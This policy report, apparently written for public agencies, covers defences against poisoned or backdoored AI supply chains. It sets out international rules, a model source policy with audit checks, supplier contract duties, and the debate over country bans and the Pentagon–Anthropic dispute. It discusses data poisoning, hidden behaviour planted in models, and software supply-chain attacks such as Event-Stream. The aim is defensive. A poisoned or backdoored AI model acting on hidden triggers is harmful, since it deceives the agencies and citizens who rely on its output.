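Britain published its voluntary Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI in January 2025. Under the code, developers who train on public data should record each source and when they obtained it, so they can later check whether a reported poisoning attack affected their data. They should also release hashes of model components. The European standards body ETSI turned the code into a technical specification, TS 104 223, and then a European standard, EN 304 223. A buyer can make the standard binding on a supplier by naming it in the contract.

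Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act legally requires high-risk AI systems to have, where appropriate, measures against poisoned training data, poisoned pretrained components and evasion attacks. High-risk uses include judging who qualifies for essential public benefits. AFIR's assistant, which helps support staff find earlier solutions, is probably not high-risk. The Act exempts systems used only for defence or national security. The original start date for most high-risk systems was August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying it to as late as December 2027. An agency should confirm which date applies to its system.

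The eight-country guidance on AI supply chains, which Australia's cyber security agency publishes, is advisory. In February 2025, Australia's Department of Home Affairs also issued a binding order against one supplier, telling agencies to remove DeepSeek from government systems and devices.

| Rule | Legal force | What it requires or proposes on open sources |
|---|---|---|
| US defence act, section 1532 | Law | No DeepSeek or High Flyer AI in Pentagon work |
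| US defence act, section 1513 | Law; reaches contractors only through purchasing rules | A framework that covers data poisoning |
| US Homeland Security order | Binding on civilian agencies | Removal of DeepSeek, including inside other products |
| GSA clause | Binding where a contract contains it | Notice of harmful changes; limits on foreign control |
| Pentagon software rules | Binding inside the department | A record of models and datasets used for software |
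| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Law, with staggered start dates | Measures against poisoning in high-risk systems |
| UK code and ETSI standard | Voluntary | Records of public training data; hashes |
| NIST overlays and eight-country guidance | Guidance | Security controls; checks on suppliers and data |
| US Senate bill | Not law | Incident reports from the largest suppliers |

### What became of CSET's recommendations

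Many of the ideas in these rules are at least five years old. *Poison in the Well* (Lohn, 2021) made ten recommendations to the American government about shared datasets, models and software. The table compares them with the public record of what the government has done. The government may have acted for reasons unrelated to the recommendations, and some of its work may be secret.

| Recommendation | Position in late 2026 |
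|---|---|
| Fund research into new attacks | Partly done, for example through TrojAI |
| Hire supply-chain specialists across government | Partly done; the NSA has an AI Security Center |
| Track who makes and distributes AI resources | Partly done; CAISI evaluates foreign models |
| List the most critical data, models and libraries | No public list is apparent |
| Keep a trusted repository of checked versions | No public one for AI models and data is apparent |
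| Run competitions to detect tampering | Done; TrojAI grew from simple image models to language models, then ended |
| Set up red teams, which attack AI systems to test them | Done at CAISI, though not necessarily at every agency Lohn named |
| Pay for basic repairs to shared resources | Unclear for AI libraries and datasets |
| Start talks on which systems nobody should attack | No agreement is apparent |
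| Keep America's lead in making and sharing resources | Mixed; many of the best open-weight models are Chinese |

According to Lawfare, the NSA's AI Security Center now has a basis in law, and section 6601 of the defence act requires it to write guidance on protecting advanced AI from theft or sabotage by foreign states. The list and the repository, which would help agencies most directly, seem to have made the least progress.

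Lohn noted that the list would be easier to draw up if every project kept an inventory of its data, models and libraries, and the Pentagon's September rules now require part of that. A government could find the components that appear in the most inventories and check those first.

Lohn proposed a repository of "known-good" versions, which is harder because nobody can yet show that a large model is free of backdoors. Guaranteeing that the stored models had no backdoors would mislead users and make the repository an attractive target. A more modest repository could hold exact copies, hashes and test results, with a note of what nobody has checked. Lohn pointed out that even a list of hashes would let agencies confirm that they had the same files as everyone else.

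### Planning for poison that gets through

Hershkovitz, writing for the Israeli research institute INSS, advises officials to assume that some poisoning will occur and to prepare procedures for working under that uncertainty. There is no confirmed public case of a government model poisoned through its pretraining data, but the assumption is still sensible for planning. Filters and scans miss well-hidden poison, and a fallback is also useful when a system breaks for other reasons.

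Hershkovitz also recommends exercises that test how people behave when an AI system's output is plausible but unreliable. AFIR could give its technicians 20 draft database corrections, two of them subtly wrong, and count how many of the errors they catch. If they approved both errors, AFIR would know that its human review was weaker than it looked. It should run the exercise on a copy of the database.

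### A model policy

The following draft would suit a medium-sized agency. The deadlines are starting points, and a small agency could combine some of the roles.

> 1. Scope. This policy covers every dataset, model, software package, simulator and live source that we use to build, train, test or run an AI system, whether or not we paid for it. It also covers these components inside products we buy.

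Unless the policy has a broad scope, staff tend to treat pilots, free downloads and commercial products as exempt. The policy also needs to cover closed products. Lohn describes how intruders added a secret password to Juniper Networks' closed firewall software, where it went unnoticed for two years.

An auditor should start from the running machines, because a register cannot reveal what staff left out of it. The auditor picks components at random and looks each one up in the register. If 5% of components were missing from the register, a sample of 59 would have about a 95% chance of including at least one:

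$$1-0.95^{59}\approx0.95$$

> 2. Source tiers. The data steward places every source in one of four tiers before anyone uses it. If a source fits two tiers, the higher-numbered tier applies.

| Tier | Sources | Evidence required |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Our own records; files straight from the body that produced them | Origin, date, custodian and hash |
| 2 | Datasets, models and packages that a known maintainer keeps in fixed versions | The same, plus the publisher's hash or signature and our test results |
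| 3 | Snapshots of sites that strangers can edit; lists of web addresses; models altered by third parties | The same, plus a list of who could have changed it and a quarantine report |
| 4 | Raw web crawls; live web search | The same where possible, plus filter tests or a list of approved domains |

Sorting sources into tiers keeps people from accepting a well-known source without checking it. Most of AFIR's downloaded software would be in tier 2, and a model from an unknown uploader would be in tier 3. The auditor asks a second data steward to assign tiers to ten sources without seeing the original tiers, then compares the results. If the two sets of tiers often differ, the definitions are too vague.

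> 3. Approval. The system's owner approves any source that the decision rule marks "use". If the verdict is "use with a control", the security officer must also approve the source. A named senior official signs for any source that needs an outside safeguard. Nobody may approve a source that they proposed.

This clause prevents a hurried engineer from deciding alone. In 2016 a student published code under misspelled names of popular packages, and it ran on 23 US government accounts and two military ones, according to Lohn. The auditor compares the date of each approval with the date the component first ran and records a failure if the approval came later, even if the component was harmless.

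> 4. Evidence. The approver sees the evidence for the tier, the decision-rule scores and a list of unknowns. Hashes use SHA-256 or a stronger function. The agency keeps the evidence while it uses the system and for three years afterwards.

Without the list of unknowns, an official who sees only successful tests might think the source is safer than it is. The policy names the hash function because Lohn found that machine-learning libraries often used MD5, an outdated function for which an attacker can prepare a harmless file and a malicious file with the same hash. The auditor recomputes a sample of hashes and reruns one recorded test. If the result differs, the agency has to explain why.

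> 5. Exceptions. An exception names the source, the reason, the extra safeguards, the person responsible and an end date no more than 90 days away. After that date, our build software rejects the source. Only an official senior to the original approver can renew an exception.

Temporary permissions easily become permanent when nobody has to keep track of them. When an exception expires, the automatic block applies to new builds but not to running systems, because abruptly shutting off a benefits service might do more harm than continuing to use the source. The auditor checks the block by trying to build a test system with an expired exception, and also counts renewals. A source on its fourth renewal is in effect a permanent part of the system, and the agency should replace it or properly justify keeping it.

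> 6. Review. We review each source once a year. We also review it when its owner, maintainer or licence changes, when we retrain a model on it, and when researchers publish a relevant new attack.

A source can become dangerous after it has been properly approved. The developer of Event-Stream, a software library with two million downloads a week, grew tired of it and handed it to a volunteer, who promptly added code to steal Bitcoin. An annual review could have missed this for months, so a component must be reviewed whenever its maintainer changes. The auditor looks up the current maintainers of 20 components and checks whether they match those in the register.

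> 7. Incident notice. Anyone who suspects tampering tells the security officer the same day, without waiting for proof. The security officer tells the maker and the national cyber security authority within 72 hours, or only the authority if the maker is a suspect.

A duty to report odd behaviour by AI systems prevents one team from investigating a component without telling the other teams that still use it. Staff should not be penalised for honest false alarms, or they will wait until they are certain before reporting. To check compliance, the auditor searches old support tickets for such behaviour and asks whether anyone reported it.

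> 8. **Recall and fallback.** Within one working day of a recall notice, we list every system, dataset and model that the recalled source affects. Each system's owner keeps a tested way to carry on without it.

An agency without good records could spend weeks looking for a recalled file while its systems kept using it. The auditor tests the clause with an unannounced drill, giving staff the hash of one file and timing how long they take to find everything that depends on it. The auditor then asks one office to work without its AI system for a morning, a test that a fallback will probably fail if it was written down but never put into practice.

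### Contract duties in plain words

An agency can ask a supplier to accept these duties:

1. Tell us which models your product uses, which base models they came from, and where their training data came from. If you don't know, write "unknown".
2. Tell us seven days before you change a model, and keep the old version available for 30 days. If an urgent security fix cannot wait, tell us the same day.
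3. Tell us within 72 hours if you suspect theft, tampering, poisoning or hidden behaviour.
4. Let us test the product with our own questions. Do not keep the questions or train on them.
5. If we name a component, tell us within two working days which of your versions contain it.
6. Require the same of every subcontractor that handles our data or supplies a model.
7. Let us stop using the product at any time, and help us move our data out.

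The duty to announce model changes is stricter than the GSA clause that Will describes, which covers only changes with a material harmful effect. A supplier might not recognise planted behaviour as harmful. With notice of every change, the agency can run its own tests first.

Suppliers will object that they update their models often and that keeping old versions costs money. A large company may refuse a small agency's request. Joint buying helps. For example, the eight Dutch ministries that share a chatbot are in a better position to insist than any one of them would be alone.

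Agencies should also work out who pays if they have to remove a product. GSA capped a contractor's liability for decommissioning costs after a termination for cause at 25% of the affected order's value. On a $1 million order, the contractor would owe at most $250,000 of those costs, and the agency would pay the rest.

None of these duties applies to a volunteer who maintains a free package or to a company whose model the agency simply downloads. For those components, the policy should make a member of staff responsible for each duty: watching for new versions, reading the security notices and keeping an old copy.

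### Paper certification

A supplier can sign a certificate without doing the check it is supposed to record. According to Harper, the Pentagon's October guidance acknowledges that suppliers closer to a model's developer usually have more information about it. A reseller three steps away may know little more than the buyer but can still sign. Under the GSA clause, contractors show compliance partly through statements from their subcontractors, so each firm may rely on the signature of the one below it.

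Certificates still give suppliers a reason to check, but auditors can't easily test whether a supplier has used "best efforts", the GSA standard for vetting subcontractors. The Senate bill would have suppliers sign every 90 days, which would keep the information more current but wouldn't make it more accurate.

An agency can improve a certificate by tying each statement to something that could be proved wrong, such as a hash, a dated test result or a named dataset, and checking a random tenth of the statements. It should also count refusals. If approvers have handled 200 applications without refusing any or asking for more evidence, they are probably not reading them.

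### Blanket bans by country

Banning every model from a hostile country is quick, and it doesn't depend on tests that nobody can perform well. It also removes suppliers that the country's government could order to cooperate. Those reasons may be enough to justify a ban for a military system.

A ban on Chinese models does not protect against an outsider who poisons public data that developers everywhere use. It is also hard to enforce, because models built on Chinese ones can have other names. A list of forbidden hashes will not identify them, because fine-tuning changes the file. The agency therefore needs a record of which models each model was built from, and both the model policy and the contract duties require one.

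A broad ban can also remove components that pose little danger. AFIR's search model, bge-m3, comes from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, but it cannot run commands or write answers. Replacing it because of its origin would take work and bring no obvious gain in security.

GSA's clause shows how a government can narrow a ban. The first draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), included a category of "American AI Systems" and prohibited any AI component from a non-US entity. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement (2026), an industry group, called this prohibition overly broad because American companies also use foreign developers, data and open-source software. Holland & Knight (2026) reports that the June version replaced the flat ban with tests of ownership, jurisdiction and foreign control. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t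 fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reports that Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies that still objected to the possible exclusion of open-source AI.

The final clause does not require contractors to pass the foreign-control requirements down to fully open models, whose makers publish the weights, code and data. Models with open weights but unpublished data get no such exception. The exception rewards disclosure, and published data lets investigators check a model after a warning. But the exception offers little protection against deliberate poisoning, because a hostile state could publish a fully open model trained on poisoned data.

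The argument over access continues in Congress. *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models* (Dille, 2026) reports that on 2 December 2026 the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, urged lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight models, citing lower costs among other benefits. Software companies have a commercial interest in cheap models, but public agencies with small budgets also have reason to want them.

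A ban works best if it names the company or model, gives the reason and has a review date. It should also let testers keep copies on isolated machines. Section 1532 similarly allows waivers for research, evaluation and some military work.

### Trust labels used for other ends

Buyers act on a label such as "untrusted supplier" without repeating the investigation behind it, which makes the label tempting to use for purposes other than security, such as protecting a domestic company or gaining an advantage in a contract dispute. A model policy should therefore require officials to state the security threat and the evidence for each label and to give the supplier a chance to reply. Each label should expire unless an official renews it. Disagreements over price or permitted uses belong in a separate record.

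Early in 2026 the Pentagon designated the American company Anthropic a supply chain risk after the two failed to agree on military use of its Claude models (Vincent, 2026, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider*). The Pentagon wanted to allow all lawful uses, while Anthropic objected to mass surveillance of Americans and to weapons that attack without human intervention. *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that an appeals court ruled 2–1 in September that the Pentagon had ample support for its position that keeping Claude in its systems is a national-security risk, and that Anthropic argues the ruling gives the government nearly unchecked power over contractors without evidence of hostility. A federal judge in San Francisco had earlier ruled for Anthropic in a parallel case. The company's request for the full appeals court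 to rehear its challenge appeared to be undecided on 20 November, when Morse wrote about it (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).
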